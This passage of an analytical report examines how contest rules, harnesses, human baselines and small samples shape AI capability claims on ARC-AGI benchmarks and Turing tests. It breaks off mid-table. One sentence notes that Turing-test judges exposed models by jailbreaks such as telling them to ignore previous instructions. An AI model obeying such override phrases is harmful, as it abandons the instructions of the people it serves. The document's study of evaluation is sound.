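The spending figures come from ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Only one of the two sets of tasks, the semi-private one, goes to companies' servers. The general rules exclude systems that use models such as GPT or Claude over the internet, and ARC Prize requires participants to publish their solutions before they receive their official private scores. The publication requirement limits selective reporting, because a team can't wait for a good score before deciding whether to reveal its method.

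Limits on computing power affect what entrants build, so a Kaggle score partly measures how well a team can compress a model. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, a program has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to answer about 340 test inputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that one open model can generate about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per input within these limits, enough for one long attempt but not two. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto the permitted hardware by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at three bits per number.

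### The 85% threshold from 2024 to 2025

Before ARC Prize existed, a 2020 Kaggle contest offered $20,000 for the best results on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Lab42 held two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes.

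In 2024, ARC Prize offered more than $1 million in total and reserved its grand prize for a score of 85% on the private set. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The competition attracted 1,430 teams, but the grand prize went unclaimed. Accounts differ on whether the best score was 55.5% or 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits the 55.5% to a team called MindsAI. That team chose not to publish its code, which the rules required, so first prize went to another team with 53.5%.

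On 20 December 2024, two weeks after naming its winners, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the semi-private tasks, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Only the second score was above 85%. OpenAI could not have claimed the prize with it, because the run far exceeded that limit and o3 was a secret model that could not run offline on Kaggle's hardware.

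The result was still a large advance, because even the cheaper run beat the best Kaggle entry by 20 percentage points. However, o3 had been trained on the public training tasks, which the rules allow, and the version OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize measured the released model at 53% with a medium amount of reasoning, compared with the score above 85% reported for o3 in December.

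ARC Prize moved its 2025 competition to a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and kept the threshold at 85%. The new puzzles look the same but combine several rules, and people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. The winning team, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24.03% on the private set, less than half the best score of the year before. The score was lower because the puzzles were harder, not because the systems had become worse, and this made the same threshold much harder to reach.

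Human scores on the two versions are not comparable either. As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score on all 100 private tasks. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task, at least partly. Nobody had to solve them all, so a program that scores 85% could outperform most of the participants.

Two commercial systems that could not have entered the 2025 competition were already ahead when it ended. ARC Prize reported a verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They cost about $2.20 and $30 per task, respectively, compared with 20 cents for NVARC's entry.

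### Four teams pass in 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. The best of them, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached 91.25%. The set has 120 tasks, so the 85% threshold was 102 tasks and Chen solved the equivalent of 109.5, because tasks with several test inputs can earn partial credit. Chen's margin of 7.5 tasks is much more comfortable than those of the 2025 olympiad systems, which would have missed gold with one point fewer.

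Press accounts made the 85% threshold seem more important to the Grand Prize than it was. Faisal writes that a score of 85% "unlocks" the prize, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received it after scoring 91.25%. But ARC Prize had already guaranteed a payout in 2026 because it was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* originally promised the Grand Prize to the top score and a separate $200,000 to the first solution to reach 85%. By June, ARC Prize was instead offering a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best write-up of a solution, marked from 0 to 5 on six criteria, and had cut the bonus for reaching 85% to $150,000. According to Faisal, the four teams shared that bonus, although the June terms had promised it to the first eligible solution.

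Under the June terms, the Grand Prize and the award for passing 85% were separate, and a team could win either without the other. Judging the write-ups lets people assess the research as well as the score, which is close to what Shieber wanted from the Loebner Prize, but it also gives the organiser more discretion. These changes don't affect Chen's 91.25%, but a claim that someone "won the Grand Prize for beating 85%" mixes up the two awards.

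### The ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small turn-based games called environments. An agent (an AI system that acts in steps) sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions, not even the goal, so it has to work out what to do by trying things. Each environment has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

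The score measures how many actions the agent needs, as well as how far it gets. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)².

The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores very little. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

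Later levels count more. In an environment with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, earns a quarter of the credit on level 4 because it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and never finishes level 5. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all environments.

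An agent that beats the baseline can earn more than 100% for a level, which can offset a slower level, but no environment can score above 100%. ARC Prize's documents differ on the maximum for a level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115%, while the formula limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%.

Ten members of the public tried each environment. ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level by ranking the people who completed it by their number of actions and taking the middle person, or the one just below the middle if an even number of people completed it. On 14 April 2026, about three weeks after the competition opened, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best person, a stricter standard, to the median. It also raised the limit on a level's credit from 100% to 115% of human efficiency, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring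 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky human run should not define the baseline and one weak level should not ruin an otherwise good result.

These are sensible reasons, but the changes also made a score of 100% considerably easier to reach while a $700,000 prize depended on it. Previously, an agent had to match the second-best person on every level of every game. No entrant seems to have gained an unfair advantage, since the best commercial model was scoring about 0.5% at the time. ARC Prize published the changes with their date, so anyone can tell which rules applied to a score.

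Critics object to how ARC Prize measures human performance. A commenter on momom2's shortform who had read the whole technical report calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two of the ten people finished it, and calculates the baseline only from people who completed the level. A typical person playing every game would therefore score well below 100%.

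That criticism is right about the meaning of "100%", but "p-hacking" is too strong a term. ARC Prize set out to collect games that people can learn quickly, so it had to select them by human results, and it published the selection rule. It also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries. Still, the selection makes the gap at launch look larger than a comparison with an average person would. By September the criticism mattered less, because GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own features for keeping its reasoning, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

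### Why nobody has won the $700,000

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter, but the prize was still unclaimed. Tufa Labs had won that year's competition with a score of 72.56%.

The commercial model and the Kaggle entries took different tests. OpenAI's model ran on the company's own servers and played the 55 semi-private environments. Kaggle entries play another 55 environments, which ARC Prize guards more closely, and must be open source and work offline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours. By comparison, ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the September run in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Even if OpenAI published its model, someone would still have to make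 it small and fast enough for the permitted hardware.

The 100% threshold is also extremely strict. An agent that plays perfectly except for failing the last level of one five-level environment loses a third of the credit for that environment, one of 55, and scores about 99.4% overall. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would not have won the grand prize even if OpenAI had met every other condition. A threshold of 85%, as in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, would have allowed a few failures.

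The organisers expected a long wait and set aside smaller guaranteed prizes for the top scores and for teams that published their work partway through the contest. Tufa Labs won the first of the milestone prizes in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt the model's play and that better base models had helped. Publishing mid-contest gives rivals time to copy good ideas, which may be one reason scores rose so quickly.

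Only scores on the private set decide the competition. Frieder reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard, higher than Tufa Labs' winning score, but the two scores come from different games. Scores on the 25 openly available games are even weaker evidence. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, and it keeps such scores off its official leaderboard. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reported a score of about 99% on these games, while the best verified score on the semi-private set was 7.78%.

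The claims "AI has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3" and "nobody has won the ARC-AGI-3 prize" are both true. The score reflects what a leading company's model can do with expensive hardware and suitable software, while the prize concerns what anyone can run cheaply with published code, which is closer to ARC Prize's stated mission of making progress open to all researchers.

### Moving the goalposts, or measuring what remains

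ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3's result and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A sceptic can see a pattern in which an organiser announces that machines can't do something, watches them do it and then announces a harder test. The organiser benefits from harder tests, because a test that every model passes attracts few entrants and little press coverage.

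ARC Prize presents this pattern as its method. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human general intelligence, which is "definitionally a moving target". Under its testing policy, ARC Prize also plans a new version roughly every year so that leaked tasks matter less.

The dates mostly support ARC Prize. It ran a public preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, and the next winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was only 24%, so it did not create ARC-AGI-3 to deny anyone a victory on ARC-AGI-2. It also kept the ARC-AGI-2 competition open in 2026 and paid out when teams passed 85%. When GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote that the model "clears this bar" and admitted it had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people.

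The change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is harder to defend as a contest rule. ARC Prize withdrew the first test from the competition before any eligible team had reached 85%. A team that spent 2024 getting close and passed with an open program in 2025 would have won nothing. This hardly matters to a scientist tracking what AI can't yet do, but it changed the terms for entrants who took the threshold as a standing offer.

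ARC Prize also has evidence that its old tests had become less informative. Its staff noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC tasks do ("Green (3)", "Magenta (6)"), although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. They suspect that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones no longer required much adaptation. The colour matches are good evidence that the model knew the format, but they don't show how much that knowledge raised its score, since a model that has practised a kind of puzzle still has to solve new examples of it.

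Whether a new version of a test moves the goalposts depends on what the organiser said the old one would show. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it repeated this in September. Releasing another version is therefore consistent with its position. But ARC Prize also puts "AGI" in the name of every test, which invites people to interpret a perfect score as proof of AGI.

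New versions make progress harder to follow because scores on each one start near zero. ARC Prize selects tasks that current systems find hard, so a low first score shows that it found a weakness, not how much AI can do overall. The time systems take to reach a high score on each version is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 had been public for more than five years when o3 scored 87.5% on it, though o3 far exceeded the spending limit. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the benchmark launched, though it used a provider adapter.

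## Experiments that keep the system fixed and change the test conditions

Unlike the organisers of a one-off contest, an experimenter can test the same system again under different conditions. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the conditions must be the cause, because the system is no more capable than before. These experiments are therefore the strongest evidence that organisers' choices affect the capability claims people can make. The clearest examples are a pair of Turing tests from 2025 and repeated tests of language models on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

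### A Turing test with random assignment

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes two experiments that randomly assigned AI systems to judges. The first had 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego. The second repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers pre-registered the same hypotheses for both.

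In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Unlike the judges at the 2014 event in London, these judges could not call both partners human or answer "unsure". Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

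A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human. Judges who guessed at random would give it 50%.

The four systems tested were the 1960s program ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge it was human and gave it recent news and some facts about the game. The persona prompt also told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. This character mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

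| System and prompt | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 36% of the time when it was given the basic prompt. The persona doubled that rate to 73%.

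Jones and Bergen had found this persona in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, from which they kept the combinations that did best. The best of many combinations usually looks better than it is because part of its lead is luck, so they tested the chosen combinations again on new people. An entrant who announced the best exploratory result without retesting it would have had much weaker evidence.

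The success could be credited to the model or to the people who wrote its instructions. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since ELIZA's wins also depend on its programmers, and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Their argument is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass. The distinction matters more for a headline that names a model, because someone who only tells GPT-4.5 to act human gets the version that won 36% of its games.

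They also argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the wins, because each win required the model to seem more human than a real person. But a judge who expects an AI to write long, polite messages may pick whichever partner writes less like that, even if that partner is the model. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### Different thresholds, different verdicts

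Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning that the shortfall was small enough to be chance. They also applied a stricter test, which required a win rate significantly above 50%. The 2014 organisers had required only that a program fool judges more than 30% of the time. The same games give different answers under the three rules:

| System and prompt | Above 30% overall | Not significantly below 50% in either group | Significantly above 50% in both groups |
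|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, persona | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMa, basic | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, basic | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| ELIZA | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o, basic | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only GPT-4.5 with the persona passes under every rule. The 30% rule is so lenient that ELIZA nearly passed it with the Prolific judges, winning 20 of 73 games when it needed 22.

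The middle rule has a different weakness in that it is easier to pass when the test is small. In a test of 20 games, a system that won 7 would pass, because random guessing produces a result at least that low about 13% of the time. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students. That is consistent with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%, so the result doesn't establish that students couldn't tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen knew about this problem and included ELIZA partly to check that their test could detect a poor imitation, which it did. The stricter rule avoids the problem because it is harder to pass with fewer games.

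The choice of judges could also have changed the announcement. Among the Prolific judges, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa scored significantly below 50%, even with the basic prompt. Researchers who ran only that experiment could have announced that both models pass without a persona. The students did much better against the basic versions, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life. The prompts also differed slightly between the groups, so the judges may not explain the whole difference.

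The conclusion also depends on the baseline used to judge the machine's score. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier public online test in which GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. GPT-4's score was far above the 30% threshold and almost exactly the 50% expected by chance, but the researchers used the human score as their baseline and reported that GPT-4 fell short of it.

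In a later test by Jones and Bergen, each judge talked to either a machine or a person, and GPT-4 scored 54%. They expect the three-person version to be harder for machines because the judge can compare the two partners directly and knows that exactly one is a machine. In other researchers' three-person tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time, which fits this expectation. But those tests used different models and people, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the format.

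### What judges ask, and for how long

Judges in the 2025 experiments made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how their partners would react, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did either. The organisers of the 1991 contest in Boston had banned this kind of "trickery or guile", which must have made their programs harder to expose. Judges were not randomly assigned to these methods, though, so those who used them may simply have been more perceptive.

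How much better expert judges would be at spotting the machine is unclear. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at it, but in 2025 they found no consistent effect of knowledge in the two groups. Neither study used a panel of specialists. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, running longer conversations and rewarding judges for correct answers. Longer conversations are particularly relevant to the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, which requires two-hour interviews. The 2025 results support the claim that GPT-4.5, with the right instructions, can pass as a person to members of the public for about five minutes. They provide very little evidence about how it would do against a suspicious expert who had several hours to question it.

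### What a model keeps between moves

A model has to infer the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, so its score depends partly on how much information from earlier moves the harness keeps available.

ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness has the same minimal design for every company's model, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The provider adapter uses memory features built by the model's own company. It keeps the model's "reasoning state", an internal record that the tester can't read, and summarises conversations that get too long (compaction).

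In July 2026, OpenAI examined what the standard set-up discarded. After each action, the model lost the private reasoning behind it, including any plans or theories. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A person in the same position would have to work out a puzzle game's rules again each turn from a list of past moves and a few notes.

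Even the standard condition has changed. ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward around the time it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, according to posts collected under ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. This correction seems sensible, since a model may not write notes if nobody has told it that they are its only memory, but "standard" scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

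### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort. The results from ARC Prize include the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
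| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The table allows a fairer comparison at equal effort. The adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and 60 at medium effort. Each figure comes from a single run, but luck is very unlikely to explain gaps this large at four settings.

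Luck could easily explain the differences among the adapter scores. The gap between 98.4% and 99.9% amounts to less than one game out of 55, so there is no good reason to think that high effort works better than maximum effort.

Reasoning effort mattered much less once the model retained its earlier work. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. The better runs were also cheaper, because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer actions and every action costs money. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

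This comparison is especially useful because ARC Prize, the organiser, ran it. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the standard harness held its models back, but ARC Prize had designed that harness and still found a large effect. However, the adapter changes several things at once, so the scores don't show how much of the effect comes from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

### The ranking depends on the harness

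Later models show the same pattern, but some gain much more from the adapter than others. Faisal gives standard scores for three of them. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, gives much higher figures without naming the harness. For the OpenAI and Google models below, these figures match the adapter scores that Faisal and ARC Prize report, so the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 very probably comes from an adapter too.

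| Model | Standard harness | Score in the summary list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.46% |

With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. In the summary list, it falls behind both OpenAI models and is almost level with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both accurately claim first place on ARC-AGI-3.

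The high scores are too close together to be much evidence of which model is best. Fable 5.2's lead over Argon in the summary list is about a seventh of one game. The standard harness separates the models far more clearly, but it partly tests how well they write notes to themselves. Fable 5.2 may be better at this useful skill, but it is a different skill from working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

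The summary list also makes progress look faster than it was. It shows GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% in July and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 99.95% in September in the same column, although only the lower score comes from the standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness for each result, and it does so on its page about Astra. Adding the label to the summary list would take almost no work and would prevent a mistake that is very easy to make.

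### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had started the argument over harnesses in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI ran its own test of Sol on the 25 public games. When it kept Sol's reasoning between moves and replaced deletion with compaction, the score rose from 13.3% with the standard harness to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

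The experiment was not perfectly controlled. OpenAI's version limited memory to 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, though OpenAI says this makes little difference because most of the text is game grids, in which one character is about one token. The public games were also open to anyone, and Sol's standard score was higher on them than on the semi-private games, even though ARC Prize considers the semi-private games easier and expects models to do better on them. With so few games, that difference could be chance.

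Even with the better settings, Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score on the same measure OpenAI estimated at 48% from ARC Prize's records. Astra, Sol's successor, later scored almost 100% with similar settings. The harness therefore can't fully explain Astra's result, since Sol did far worse with much the same one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 got its score on the semi-private games with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that there was only time to test it at high reasoning effort. The games and the harness differed as well as the model, so the comparison can't establish which model was better.

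Opus 5 also scored higher later, when Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% using the model with its own software. Outsiders can't run the semi-private games, so this score was presumably on the public ones. If the result holds up, the 30.2% score greatly understated Opus 5's ability in July, just as Sol's score understated Sol's.

### Schema, and software that does more of the work

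Zeng and colleagues went much further than OpenAI with a harness called Schema, which does more than help a model remember. Under Schema, the model writes the rules of a game as a computer program, checks whether the program predicts what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Two Claude models together reached 98.98%, the source of the project's headline claim of about 99%. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them.

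Schema's scores also depend on a rule for second tries. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and the researchers kept the higher score. For the other result, Sol played at extra-high effort, then replayed its weak games at maximum effort.

This rule can raise a score without any improvement in play. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 70 or 90 on a game each time it plays. Its average is 80. Under Schema's rule, it keeps a 90 at the first try but gets another chance after a 70, so its average becomes

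½ × 90 + ½ × (½ × 90 + ½ × 70) = 85.

The extra five points come entirely from the rule. The rule also requires someone to check the scores between tries, which a user with a new problem usually can't do.

Second tries can't explain most of Schema's result. The better of two scores is never more than their sum, so if two runs each averaged 13.3%, keeping the better score on every game could produce at most 26.6%. Schema reached 95.35%, so the harness must have helped a great deal. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule and applied it equally to both results. Still, the 99% is a score for two models with software and a second try, so it shouldn't be credited to either model alone.

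A harness can also supply knowledge of the games themselves. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, tested Google's small Gemini Flash model on public games. The model scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6's earlier play. Agno argues that the notes passed on understanding rather than stored solutions, because the model still failed one game that a stored solution would have solved. Either way, the games were no longer new to the model, so the higher score doesn't measure how well it learns an unfamiliar game.

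The Decoder reported in its coverage of the ARC-AGI-3 launch that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a small sample, but this result is the best argument for keeping such harnesses out of official tests, because their makers can solve part of the problem in advance and the model gets credit for their work.

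### Neutral or provider-specific testing

ARC Prize argues for a neutral harness so that every model gets the same help. If each company brings its own software, a difference in scores may come from the software rather than the model. A common harness also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see. François Chollet, who created the tests, has argued that a truly general AI should not need outside help designed for the task, since ordinary people manage without it.

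OpenAI argues that no harness is neutral. It says its models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under conditions users never face. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked memory features available in Anthropic's. If it did, the conditions were unequal even by ARC Prize's own standard.

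OpenAI is right that identical software can disadvantage some models much more than others, and the large changes between the two rankings are good evidence of this. But when companies use their own settings, each can pick whatever makes its model look best. Testers also can't read the stored reasoning, so they have to trust that it contains only what the company says it does.

Chollet answered by distinguishing general tools from special ones. He rules out a harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies. He thought the resulting "potential parity issue" was tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. By that standard, OpenAI's two settings are acceptable. Schema probably isn't, since its makers designed it around games that don't explain their rules.

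In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score. This is better than publishing only one, because a company choosing software for its staff needs to know what a model can do with the features it will have, while a researcher comparing models needs to know whether the same help produces the same results. Running both is more expensive, though, and the two Astra runs behind the well-known scores cost almost $45,000.

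### Which score supports which claim

Each score supports a fairly narrow claim, and the wording should name the harness and the games:

| Score | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 62.7%, standard | With minimal software, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, adapter | Developers who use OpenAI's memory features can get almost perfect play on these games |
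| Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2%, standard | Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's best model when both had minimal software |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 100%, adapter | With OpenAI's own features, the model earned full marks on the semi-private games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.3%, OpenAI's settings | Better memory almost tripled the model's score on the public games |
| Two Claude models, 99%, Schema | Specialised software and second tries can bring existing models close to full marks on the public games |

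OpenAI's headline score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%. OpenAI opened the model's launch page by saying that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that there is almost no room left for a higher score. According to TNW, a draft for journalists had given 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum effort. The published figure matches the run at high effort, which is consistent with OpenAI's stated practice of reporting the best score at any effort level.

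Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is accurate, and it is relevant to customers because they can use the same settings. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used its own harness, with two changes that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The comparison with other models is much harder to defend. OpenAI's results table puts the 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which both come from the standard harness, and OpenAI doesn't mention that difference in the footnote. If all three scores had come from the standard harness, Astra's would have been 62.7%, which is still a very large lead.

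## Statistics: how thresholds, small samples and repeated tries produce passes

A system's score can vary under the same contest rules because the judges or problems are different, or because the model happens to write a worse answer. This luck matters most when a contest is small and has a fixed threshold. The 2014 Turing test in London had only thirty judges, and a program passed if it fooled more than 30% of them.

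### Ten judges out of thirty

The winning chatbot, Eugene Goostman, fooled ten of the thirty judges by the organisers' count. Those judges were a sample of all the people who might have done the job, so ten out of thirty is only an estimate of the share of that larger group the program would fool. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result is compatible with a program that fools one person in five or one that fools half.

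If *p* is the true rate, the probability that a program fools at least ten of thirty judges is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(30, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(30 − k), summed from k = 10 to k = 30,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of thirty. For *p* = 0.25 the sum is 0.197, so a program that fools only a quarter of people, and ought to fail, passes about one time in five.

Five programs took part. If each had a true rate of 25%, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − (1 − 0.197)^5, or about 67%. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

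| True rate | One program passes | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 27% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 93% |
| 35% | 64% | 99% |
| 40% | 82% | almost 100% |

The formula assumes that the organisers drew the judges at random and that the judges' verdicts were independent. The last column also assumes that the five programs' results were independent, which they were not. As Warwick and Shah explain, every judge tested all five programs, and the five judges in a session met the same five hidden humans. A trusting judge could therefore help several programs at once, so passes would tend to occur together. The probability of at least one pass would then be lower than 67%, though no lower than the 20% for a single program.

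The five programs fooled 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 judges, an average of 20%. If each program had a true 20% chance of fooling a judge, the organisers would still have had up to a 27% chance of announcing a pass. The programs may not have differed in ability. In a chi-squared test that treats the verdicts as independent, five equally good programs would produce a spread at least this wide about 8% of the time.

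Goostman's true rate may well have been above 30%, but thirty judges were too few to show it. A program with a true rate of exactly 30% would fool ten or more judges 41% of the time. To bring that risk below 5%, the organisers would have needed a pass mark of fourteen judges.

Goostman had also competed in 2012, when it scored 29%, again with thirty judges, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* confirms that the same five programs took part both times. If each program had thirty tests at both events, a program with a constant true rate of 30% would have had a 65% chance of passing at least once. Goostman's creator said the team had improved how the program handled conversation. That could explain the higher score in 2014, but so could luck, because the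 difference is only about one judge in thirty.

### One judge either side of the threshold

In 2012 Popular Science wrote that Goostman had "nearly reached" Turing's bar. Two years later, Goostman scored about four percentage points higher and the University of Reading announced a historic milestone, although the evidence had hardly changed. Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges in 2014, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 51%. If it had fooled nine, the interval would have been 17% to 48%.

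The loss of information is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a reader knows that Goostman's true rate is either 25% or 35% and thinks the two equally likely. The table gives the probability the reader should assign to 35% after hearing the result:

| What the reader hears | Nine judges fooled | Ten judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
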